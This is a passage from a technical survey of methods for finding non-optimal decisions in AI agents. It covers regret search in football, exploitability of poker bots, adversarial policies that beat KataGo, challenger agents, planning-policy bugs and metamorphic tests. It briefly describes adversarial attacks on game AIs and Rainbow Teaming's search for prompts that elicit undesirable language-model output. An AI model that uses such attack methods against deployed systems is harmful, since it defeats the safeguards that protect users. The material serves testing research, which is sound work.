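These examples are good candidates for non-optimal decisions. TiZero's players can observe the positions of both teams, so the reference policy does not win by knowing where a hidden player is, and both policies face the same opponent. The slow-running example is weaker evidence about attacking decisions, because walking past the defence may work only against TiZero, but it does reveal a fault in TiZero's defending.

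The regret estimates are less reliable than the videos. The game is partly random, so a search that keeps the highest of many estimates will also keep some that are high only by chance. Suppose two equally good policies each score in half their games from a certain position. If each plays four games, the chance that the first scores in all of them and the second in none is 1 in 256. After trying 1,000 such positions, a search has a 98% chance of finding at least one with an estimated regret of 1 where the true regret is zero. A tester should therefore replay the saved positions many times before counting them as faults.

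Later versions of TiZero exposed higher regret than earlier ones, so the measured regret depends on the choice of reference policies. TiZero could also be making mistakes that none of the 51 policies would avoid.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a later use of the same kind of search outside football. Rainbow Teaming searches for varied prompts that cause a language model to produce undesirable output, and it has helped test models including Meta's Llama 3. It scores the output for properties such as safety, not for regret.

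### Opponents as environments

An opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment, like a corridor that is sometimes blocked, so the tester can search over opponents as well as starting positions, and may need to search over both together. Suppose opponent A causes a regret of 5 on each of two racetracks, while opponent B causes 0 on the first and 9 on the second. A causes more regret on average, but the highest regret comes from B. MAESTRO, a training method in Samvelyan's thesis, handles this by keeping a separate collection of high-regret environments for each opponent.

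For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the standard measure of weakness is exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent wins on average beyond the value of the game. The value is the average result when both sides play optimally, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The table shows each row player's average result against each choice by the opponent. The agent in the last row plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

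| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 0.25 per game, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An adversary that always played rock would break even on average, which could wrongly suggest that the agent had no weakness. Any adversary's average winnings minus the value of the game are a lower bound on exploitability.

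In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses all three options equally often has zero exploitability. It breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays paper, but playing scissors would win every game, so its regret against that opponent is 1. Exploitability compares the agent's worst result with the best guarantee available to any policy, while regret compares the agent's result with that of the best reply to a particular opponent.

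An agent with positive exploitability may still have made a good decision. If most opponents play scissors too often, an agent is right to favour rock, even though a player who always chose paper would beat it. The tester has to decide whether to judge the agent against its usual opponents or a worst-case one.

### Poker programs that lose more than a player who always folds

In two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, researchers can compute a best response exactly. According to Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015. The solution took more than 900 years of processor time and fills 11 terabytes. Limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, while the no-limit version used in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰, far too many to compute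 an exact best response.

Lisý and Bowling therefore use a simpler adversary, which they call local best response. It has access to the program's strategy but not to its cards. At the start of each hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities according to how often the program would take that action with each pair. The office robot makes the same kind of belief update about its location.

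To choose its own action, the adversary looks one step ahead and assumes that neither player will bet again afterwards. Let w be its probability of winning, P the size of the pot, and c the amount it must pay to stay in the hand. Relative to folding, the average gain from calling is

wP − (1 − w)c.

If it raises by a, the program may fold, with probability f. Let w′ be the adversary's probability of winning against the hands that do not fold. The average gain from raising is then

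fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips, the adversary has no bet to call, and it has a 40% chance of winning. Staying in without betting is worth 4 chips. If it bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and the adversary wins 25% of the time when the program doesn't fold. The bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so the adversary bets.

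Lisý and Bowling first tried this adversary on a player that always calls. That player's true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. The results depend heavily on what the adversary is allowed to do.

| Permitted actions | Winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 big blinds |
| Large bets in all four rounds | 34 big blinds |
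| Large bets in the last two rounds only | 49 big blinds |

Allowing bets in fewer rounds raised the adversary's winnings because it tends to bet everything too early, when it is only slightly ahead, instead of waiting for more cards.

The next experiments ran local best response against programs from several years of the competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. In the 2016 tournament, each match between the top three programs was decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Against local best response, the tested programs lost several big blinds per hand. Every one was therefore more exploitable than a player that folds every hand, which loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

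Always folding is still a poor strategy, because it loses 0.75 big blinds per hand to every opponent, whereas the programs lose heavily only to an opponent that can exploit them. Tournament results show how a program performs against the other entrants, which may not try to exploit its weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to the way the programs group similar hands and play them identically to save memory. A smaller part came from the limited set of bet sizes the programs consider.

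### A superhuman Go player that loses to a weak one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The number of tree visits measures how much it searches before each move.

The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run the network on any position but cannot inspect the network's internal values. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, training starts with an early version of KataGo and switches to stronger ones as the adversary improves.

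The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary was trained against the protected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also works against the original program, which lacks the added rule.

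| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

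The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays badly overall and loses to human amateurs. The amateurs also serve as a comparator, since they see the full board, as KataGo does, and beat the same opponent. KataGo's losses are therefore strong evidence that it made bad decisions. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

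An average score can hide a weakness like this because ordinary opponents seldom reach the positions that expose it. Suppose a program loses every game in which a large ring of its stones comes under attack, but this happens in only one ordinary game in 10,000. Fixing the weakness would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, yet an opponent that can force this situation in every game will win every game. Self-play gave KataGo little training in these positions because neither side tried to create them.

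### Testing again after a repair

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary then lost almost every game, and in May 2023 it won none of 50 against a version of KataGo that used only 32 search visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

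Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The table shows how new adversaries performed against the repaired programs.

| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's search | Adversary's wins |
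|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Captures a ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Adversary that skipped the nine rounds | 512 visits | 81% |

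The adversary in the last row needed less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. In the first row, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, but ring attacks still beat it.

The nine-round program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. A tester who replayed those attacks would have concluded that the weakness was gone. To judge a repair, the tester has to train a new adversary against the repaired agent.

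### When an adversary finds nothing

An adversary's failure to beat an agent is weak evidence that the agent is good. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. The ninth-round adversary later beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that the three versions were no more robust than the final version.

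A tester can check an adversary by first using it on an agent with a known fault, such as Lisý and Bowling's always-calling poker player. Against it, an adversary restricted to folding and calling misses a weakness worth 50 big blinds per hand, so that adversary's failure to beat another program would be weak evidence that the program plays well. A test report should also state how much computing power the adversary used, because a weakness found using 5% of the computing power spent on training the agent is more worrying than one that needs ten times the training amount.

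A search may also find no regret because the reference policy is weak. Adding reference policies can raise but never lower the largest regret found, but showing that no better policy exists would require an exact solution.

Adversaries may also find situations that never occur in practice. This is less of a concern in Go, where the adversary can only make legal moves from the normal starting position, so every position it reaches can occur in a real game. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. It is more of a concern for MADRID, which places players directly on the pitch. Some of its arrangements may never arise in a match, and the search doesn't estimate how likely they are. A tester can look for similar positions in recorded matches, or check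 whether TiZero also passes to offside players in full games. If it does, the unusual starting position only made the fault easier to find.

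## Comparison of the agent with a second agent or a planner

MADRID had 51 reference policies to compare TiZero with. A tester who has only the agent under test must first find something to compare it with, which could be a newly trained agent, a planner or an older version of the same agent. All three allow differential testing, which software engineers use to compare two programs on the same input. If two calculators give different answers to the same sum, a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer.

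Decisions need a different rule because two agents can act differently and both do well. The tester therefore compares their returns from the same starting state and checks that any difference is not due to chance.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random draw in the simulator, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Fixing the key makes a test repeatable but doesn't make it fair, because a key that blocks the parcel robot's short corridor blocks it on every repeat. When chance affects the outcome, the tester has to compare average results over many keys.

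### Delta: a challenger trained on safety tests

He and colleagues built Delta, a three-stage tool that trains a second agent, the challenger, on records of the first agent's safety tests.

1. A safety-testing program called CureFuzz runs the agent from many starts for two hours and looks for crashes. Delta records every state, action, reward and next state.
2. An offline learning algorithm trains the challenger on these records alone, without using the simulator.
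3. A search runs both agents from new starts for another two hours and reports an issue whenever the challenger does better.

The challenger can outperform the agent it learned from by combining parts of different runs. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes reaches a junction quickly in the left lane and then takes a slow exit, and sometimes arrives slowly in the right lane and takes a fast exit. A challenger that learns to treat the two lanes alike can combine the quick approach with the fast exit, even though the robot never did both in one run.

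Delta reports an issue if

R(τ_ca) > R(τ_aut) + δ,

where τ_ca and τ_aut are the runs of the challenger and the agent under test from the same start, R is the total reward, and δ is a margin of zero or more. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments.

The search keeps a collection of starts. It repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly and runs both agents from the new start. The probability of picking a start is proportional to its "energy",

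E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I),

where α, β and λ are weights.

- D measures novelty. Delta trains one neural network to imitate another, whose random weights never change. The imitation is worse in states unlike those already visited, so D is the average error over the agent's run.
- A measures regret and equals exp(R(τ_ca) − R(τ_aut)).
- I is the share of regions visited by the agent that the challenger also visited. A low value means the two behaved differently.

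The exponential gives large gaps much more weight. A gap of 1 makes A about 2.7, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000. Unless the tester rescales the rewards, a few starts could take up most of the search.

### Results in five environments

He et al. tested Delta in five standard simulations. The agent balances a pole on a cart in CartPole, drives an underpowered car up a hill in MountainCar, and swings up a two-part pendulum in Acrobot. In Hopper and Walker2D, it controls walking robots with one and two legs, respectively. The table shows results for BCQ, the most effective of three offline learning algorithms. BCQ keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the records.

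| Environment | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Issues, Delta | Issues, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

Delta found about 2,518 issues per environment, and its average lead over the best other method was 50.2%. Every method used the same challenger to judge the results, so the comparison measures only how well each one chose its starts. The other three methods were designed to find crashes and do not use regret to choose starts, so Delta had a built-in advantage.

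There is also some doubt about one of the competitors, MDPFuzz. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) found that in most cases MDPFuzz did worse than a simplified version that did not favour unexplored situations. The study also reports severe bugs in the original code, and He and colleagues used the officially released version. However, MDPFuzz was the strongest competitor only in Acrobot, so these problems probably do not explain most of Delta's lead.

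He and colleagues also removed each part of the energy formula in turn. Averaged over the five environments, the number of issues found fell by 36% without regret, 33% without the measure of different behaviour and 26% without novelty. The first two figures are close, and in CartPole removing the measure of different behaviour did more harm than removing regret, though He and colleagues call regret the most important part for finding many issues. Novelty mattered most for variety. Without it, the number of distinct issues in CartPole fell from 81 to 39.

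### What the number of issues means

With δ at zero, even a trivial gap counts as an issue. MountainCar gives a reward of −1 per step, so Delta reports an issue if the challenger finishes one step sooner in a run of about 130. In Hopper, rewards vary continuously, so two different agents will almost never tie. If they are equally good, each will beat the other from roughly half of all starts, and a tester who swapped their roles would find about as many issues in the challenger. Acrobot had the most issues of any environment, even though its challenger was slightly worse than the agent on average.

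Each issue still shows that a higher return was possible, because these environments are deterministic. But He and colleagues do not report the size of the gaps or the number of starts they tried, so we can't tell how much reward the agents lose or how often. A tester could set δ to the smallest loss worth fixing. In Hopper, 1% of the agent's average reward would be about 32 points. The average loss over randomly chosen starts would be more informative than the number of issues found by a search that looks for losses.

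Many issues are near-duplicates. He et al. divided the possible starts into a grid and found that MountainCar's 3,752 issues fell into 58 cells. They also grouped the agent's runs from these starts by similarity. MountainCar had three or four groups, and Hopper had between 57 and 1,030, depending on how similar two runs had to be to share a group.

### When the challenger does not win

He and colleagues' conclusion that an unbeaten agent is near-optimal is especially doubtful here, because the challenger learns from the agent's behaviour and may have the same blind spots. The always-long robot's records, for example, contain no trips through the short corridor, so a challenger that stays close to the recorded actions will also take the long one.

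The results also depend heavily on how the challenger learns. Against the same MountainCar agent, a challenger that imitated the recorded actions found 1,243 issues, about a third as many as BCQ. The challenger trained with CQL, the third algorithm, earned a higher average reward than BCQ's but found only 2,144 issues. A tester who used only one of these two challengers would have underestimated the number of starts where the agent could do better. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, which is a safer interpretation.

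### Retraining on the challenger's wins

He and colleagues then trained each agent further on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it. They replayed the starts that had caused safety failures and ran a new two-hour search for failures.

| Environment | Reward before | Reward after | Failures before | Same starts after retraining | New search after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 500 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
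| MountainCar | −129.8 | −125.4 | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −75.2 | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,247 | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,399 | 252 | 6 | 105 |

Average reward rose in every environment, and the agents failed less often. As with KataGo's repairs, the new search measures the improvement better than replaying old failures does. In Walker2D, failures fell by 98% on the old starts but by only 58% in the new search.

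Some of these safety failures are just cases of poor performance. An agent fails in MountainCar if it takes more than 200 steps, and in Acrobot if its reward falls below −100. Unsurprisingly, training for higher reward reduces these failures. Hopper and Walker2D provide better evidence about safety because a failure there means the robot has fallen over or exceeded its joint limits.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the challenger's wins from that of more training. He and colleagues retrained the agents with CQL, and their CQL challengers had already scored 499.8 in CartPole and −126.6 in MountainCar after learning from the ordinary records. Retraining on the wins added very little to those scores. The case for using the wins is stronger in Walker2D, where the CQL challengers averaged 3,997 and the retrained agent 4,399.

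### False alarms in a noisy environment

To test Delta under uncertainty, He and colleagues added random gusts of wind to Hopper. They ran each agent five times from every start and reported an issue if a one-sided Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.05. The test compares each of the challenger's five returns with each of the agent's, making 25 pairs. If there are no ties, the challenger must have the higher return in at least 21 of them.

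When two agents are equally good, the challenger will sometimes meet this standard by chance. Of the 252 ways to divide ten ranked results into two groups of five, 12 give the challenger at least 21 wins, so the false alarm rate is 12/252, or about 4.8%, per start.

| Starts tried with no real difference | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 48 |
| 1,844 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 476 |

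Delta reported an average of 88 issues in this environment, and about 1,844 starts with no real difference between the agents would produce that many by chance. In the version without wind, Delta found 1,739 issues in two hours, so it must have tried at least that many starts, with two runs for each. The noisy version needs ten runs per start, so at the same speed Delta would have tried at least 350 starts and produced about 17 false alarms if the agents were equally good. If only one start in five led to an issue in the version without wind, the estimates rise to about 1,740 starts and 83 false alarms.

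The best other method reported 32 issues in the same time. If it tried a similar number of starts, false alarms would not explain the difference between the two totals, but they could still make up a large share of both.

With only five runs per agent, a stricter threshold would not solve the problem. The usual Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, but the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/252, or about 0.004, so no result could pass once the search had tried 13 starts. A tester can instead use the first result only to flag starts, then rerun each flagged start with new random draws. If 48 false alarms each get 20 new runs per agent and must pass at the 0.001 level, about 0.05 false alarms would remain on average.

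Even a statistically correct test may find fault with the better agent, because it compares rankings and ignores the size of each loss. Suppose a blocked trip through the short corridor takes 60 minutes instead of 20. At p = 0.2, the short corridor then averages 15.2 minutes, so a robot that takes the long one is right. But a challenger that takes the short corridor will find it clear on all five trips with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. When that happens, it wins all 25 pairs, and the test reports an issue in the better robot. To test for non-optimal decisions, the tester should compare average returns over enough runs to include rare outcomes with large losses.

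### Policy bugs in AI planning

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug as a state from which another policy would do better. In symbols, state s is a bug in policy π if

|V^π(s) − V\*(s)| > 0.

The return V can measure the cost of a plan or just whether the policy reaches its goal. Regret is the difference in V between the best policy and the tested policy, so unavoidable failures do not count as bugs.

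A bug is a state, and the bad decision may come later in the run. Judging each action separately would miss some faults. Suppose a robot can reach its goal from either of two rooms and can also walk between them. A robot that always walks to the other room will never reach the goal, but if only reaching the goal matters, no single move is a mistake, because the goal is still within reach afterward. Comparing the values of actions catches this fault only if delay lowers those values.

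Confirming a bug can be as hard as finding the best plan, so Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether estimates of the best plan's cost would help. They proved that a tester who has only upper and lower bounds on this cost can confirm a bug only by finding an upper bound below the policy's own cost. Suppose a robot takes 14 minutes to cross a building. Finding a 12-minute route proves that the robot chose badly, even if a still faster route exists. Knowing that a straight line would take 9 minutes does not prove it, because walls may block the direct path.

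Steinmetz and colleagues used several programs to look for better plans than those that neural-network policies produced for standard planning problems. One program, Aras, tries to improve the policy's plan. Another, Lookahead, tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue from there. In Gripper, the task is to carry balls between rooms; in Blocksworld, to rearrange stacks of blocks; in Transport, to deliver packages; and in Floortile, to paint a floor without getting trapped. The figures are averages over several versions of each problem.

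| Problem | States tested | Policy reached the goal | Better plan found by Lookahead | Better plan found by Aras | Failures that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 58 | 58 | 15% | 90% | No failures |
| Blocksworld | 145 | 28 | 49% | 20% | 100% |
| Transport | 151 | 51 | 37% | 49% | 100% |
| Floortile | 186 | 1.5 | 34% | 49% | 5% |

The two columns for better plans cover only states from which the policy reached the goal. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal, so a test that checked only for success would have found no faults, but Aras found a better plan in 90% of cases. In Floortile, the policy nearly always failed, but 95% of those failures were unavoidable.

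Neither program was consistently better. Lookahead found more than twice as many bugs as Aras among the solved Blocksworld states, but far fewer in Gripper. The true percentages may be higher than either program found, because Steinmetz and colleagues could not compute optimal plans for most of these problems.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes a way to recognise some bugs by comparing a policy's results on related states, without finding a better plan.

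In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid danger whatever happens. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy might reach danger, and a fault is an action that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates into a wall, its state when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier may also count as a bug, because a safer policy could have avoided the wall from there. The fault is the later action after which no policy could guarantee avoiding the wall. Jain and colleagues find it by working backwards along the run.

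They can also limit how often the safe policy departs from the original. If the safe policy needs to change at most one decision on any run, the bug may be easy to repair. Their experiments suggest that these safety checks can take much less computation than finding the lowest-cost plan. The safe policy's success also cannot be due to luck, because the policy must work under every outcome. But this standard ignores probability, so it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a likely accident.

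### Separating agent errors from impossible tasks

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, which uses a planner to check whether a task the agent failed was possible. AIProbe generates 10,000 tasks by sampling evenly across the range of each setting, such as the size of a grid or the position of an obstacle. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator and stops at the first one that works. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error.

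The clearest results come from Lava, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The unmodified agent failed on an average of 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks, all of which were impossible. Mehta and colleagues then made a version of the agent whose model of the grid did not include lava. This version failed on the same impossible tasks and on 2,138 others that the planner could solve.

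These additional failures show a fault in the system as a whole, but not that the agent chose badly given its information. An agent that cannot detect lava may be right to take the shortest route, while the planner learns where the lava is by trying actions in the simulator.

AIProbe's planner stops at the first plan it finds, so the tool does not test whether a successful agent could have done better. The planner also works only in deterministic environments and performs poorly in large ones. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues compared it with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones. Given 30 minutes per task, breadth-first search showed that 20 Flappy Bird tasks were impossible, while AIProbe's planner classified 817 as impossible. Both methods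 produced the same totals in Lava, so the Lava results are more reliable. The published counts also need some caution, because the number of failures reported for the unmodified agent in an aircraft simulation varies from 54 to 483 between tables.

### Which starts to try

A comparator can expose a mistake only from the start states that the tester tries. Steinmetz and colleagues generated states by taking random walks from earlier ones. When they favoured steps that led to long runs by the policy, the share of states with avoidable failures rose from 9% to 64% in Blocksworld and from 18% to 51% in Transport. But the search took longer to find its first bugs because it had to run the policy to evaluate each possible step.

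They also tried keeping only states with some new combination of features. This barely changed the share of states that were bugs, but it made the bugs more varied. In Transport, the number of separate regions with avoidable failures rose from an average of 1.1 to 5.7. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) instead favour starts from which the policy nearly repeats itself, takes detours or fails to make steady progress towards the goal. This often helped them find more bugs.

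Searching only for failures can be misleading, because some of the tasks found may be impossible to solve. Mehta and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to design 10,000 Lava tasks on which the agent was likely to fail. The unmodified agent failed on 8,793 of them, compared with 6,815 of the evenly sampled tasks. The agent had solved every solvable task in the even sample, so GPT-4o probably just produced more impossible ones.

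### Choosing a comparator

An older version of the agent takes the least work to set up as a comparison because it already exists, and the tester can reuse saved starts and keys after every update. Suppose an update makes the threshold robot switch corridors at p = 0.3 instead of 0.375. At p = 0.35, the old version takes the short corridor and averages 9.6 minutes, while the new version takes the other corridor and needs 10 minutes. The tester can detect this loss by comparing the two versions, but would miss it if both switched at 0.3.

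| Comparator | Main cost | What a reliable win proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Running both versions | The update made the agent worse from this start | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Challenger trained on the agent's records | Safety tests, training and a search | A policy with the same observations can do better | Actions missing from the records |
| Planner | A separate search for each start | A better plan exists | Better plans beyond its time limit |

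In an uncertain environment, a win is reliable only if it holds across many random draws that the comparator could not see in advance.

A tester can use these comparators in order, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The tester can compare every update with the older version, then use a challenger to search for mistakes that both versions share. The planner is most useful for serious failures and for starting states where the challenger did no better than the agent, because it can try actions that neither the agent nor the challenger has taken.

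## Comparison of the agent with itself on altered tasks

A challenger like Delta's takes time to train, and a planner may run out of time before it finds a better plan. Metamorphic testing needs neither a challenger nor a planner, because it compares an agent's results on two related tasks. For example, a search for hotels in Rome under €100 should not return more hotels than a search for all hotels in Rome. If it does, we know the search engine has a fault without knowing how many hotels Rome has.

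Gross and colleagues define a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule of the form

r_i(x, y) ⟹ r_o(P(x), P(y)),

where r_i relates two inputs and r_o relates the two results. To test decision quality, the tester alters a task so that an optimal agent's cost can move in only one direction. If the agent's cost moves the other way, at least one of its decisions was non-optimal.

### Why a compulsory stop cannot shorten the shortest route

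Suppose a robot knows the map and travels from A to C. Let c\*(A, C) be the cost of the cheapest route, and c\*(A, B, C) the cost of the cheapest route that stops at B on the way. Every route from A through B to C is also a route from A to C, so the cheapest of them cannot beat the cheapest route overall:

c\*(A, B, C) ≥ c\*(A, C).

Now suppose the robot takes 14 minutes to go from A to C, but 12 minutes when the tester adds a stop at B. It could have taken the 12-minute route in the first place, so

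c\*(A, C) ≤ 12 < 14.

The original route was therefore at least 2 minutes longer than necessary. The tester has proved this without computing c\*(A, C), which may be well below 12.

The same argument works for any alteration that only removes options. The proven fault is always in the easier task, where the agent did worse despite having every option it had in the harder one.

Passing the test proves much less. A robot that always takes twice as long as necessary would satisfy the relation for every stop, because doubling both sides of the inequality preserves it. Gross and colleagues describe metamorphic relations as necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

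In the parcel robot example, the best possible average time is 10 minutes or 4 + 16p, whichever is smaller, so raising the blockage probability p can never reduce it. An overconfident robot that switches to the long corridor at p = 0.5 instead of 0.375 averages 11.2 minutes at p = 0.45 and 10 minutes at p = 0.55, and this drop exposes the fault. An overcautious robot that switches at p = 0.3 loses about a minute just above that value, but this relation misses the fault because the robot's average time never falls as p rises.

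### Making the task easier

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros et al., 2022) tests an agent by making a task easier and checking whether the agent can still do it. The paper calls state t a relaxation of state s if any policy that avoids failure from s can be adapted to avoid it from t, whatever the random events. On a simulated highway, removing a car ahead of the agent creates a relaxation, because the driving decisions that avoided all the traffic also avoid the traffic that remains. So if the agent crashes only when the car is removed, the crash was avoidable.

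Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P\*(s) the lowest failure probability of any policy. If t is a relaxation of s but π fails more often from t, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

so another policy would fail less often from t. A faster test fixes the simulator's random draws and compares one run from each state. Eniser and colleagues call an avoidable failure under fixed draws a seed-bug. They warn that the decisions behind it may be good ones under other draws, as with the parcel robot on a blocked day.

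The experiments tested agents in three games: driving on the highway, landing a spaceship and walking on two legs. The testing program collects varied states by random walks and compares each with up to 500 slightly harder versions. The changes must be small, because the agent would probably fail on a much harder version too. On the highway, where the exact answer could also be computed, the relation identified an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 faulty states (94%). With fixed draws, it identified 71.2 of 79.8 seed-bugs (89%).

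In the landing game, at least half of the agent's crashes were unavoidable, so a test that counted every crash as a bug would have raised many false alarms. About 98% of the seed-bugs found in this game passed a check that compared failure rates over repeated runs.

Those failure rates are estimates from 50 runs each. With up to 500 comparisons per state, some apparent differences may be due to chance, as in Delta's tests with random gusts of wind. Eniser and colleagues leave statistical confidence bounds to future work.

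The relaxations were designed by hand, and some are less certain to make the task easier than removing a car is. In the landing game, the relaxation is to lower the ground. A spaceship that repeated its old actions would reach the ground later and at a different speed, so the relation relies on the assumption that a good pilot can always benefit from the extra height.

### Relations that a program can derive

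*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* removes the manual step for planning problems with a complete model and no randomness. A program computes a number D(s, t) for pairs of states, such that

D(s, t) ≤ c\*(s) − c\*(t),

where c\*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s. If the agent's own plan from s costs c(s), a plan from t exists that costs no more than c(s) − D(s, t). The agent has made a mistake if its plan from t costs more.

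For example, suppose the program shows that t needs at most 3 minutes more than s, so D(s, t) = −3. If the robot takes 10 minutes from s, then 13 minutes must be enough from t. If it takes 15, it has wasted at least 2 minutes. Unlike a simple relaxation, this comparison works even when t is the harder state.

Eisenhut and colleagues first compared each test state with up to ten altered versions. Their second method stored the best known upper bound on the cost from every state and updated the bounds of related states whenever one improved. They also combined this method with programs that search for better plans. The table shows the percentage of test states in which each approach found a mistake, for four of the nine problems they tried.

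| Problem | Altered versions | Shared bounds | Search for better plans | Shared bounds and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

The combination was clearly better than either of its parts in five of the nine problems, including Satellite. In VisitAll, which is not in the table, it found mistakes in 82.0% of states, compared with 69.5% for search alone. In Gripper, Storage and Transport, it was almost no better than search alone. Shared bounds also usually found mistakes earlier than the search programs did.

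### Choosing alterations with planted faults

Mutation testing helps a tester choose which tests to run by planting small faults in copies of a program and seeing which tests expose them. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning*, by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, applies this idea to planners. The method uses planted faults to select the states for the metamorphic tests, according to *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* by Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025).

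In the corridors, a tester could plant the threshold of 0.5 as a fault. Comparing p = 0.45 with p = 0.55 exposes it, but comparing 0.1 with 0.2 does not, so the tester would keep the first pair. No pair would expose a planted threshold of 0.3, so the tester would need another relation to detect it. The selection depends on the planted faults, however, and real mistakes may be of a different kind.

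Metamorphic relations can also test planners that route several robots at once. *MET-MAPF* proposes ten relations for this problem, where a plan should avoid both collisions and unnecessarily long paths.

### Traffic scenes that leave the best path open

In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether a self-driving car keeps to the best path after a change that should not affect that path. They used Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, in six simulated scenes, including a left turn and a U-turn. They checked by hand that the car took the best path in each original scene. Decictor then repeats four steps.

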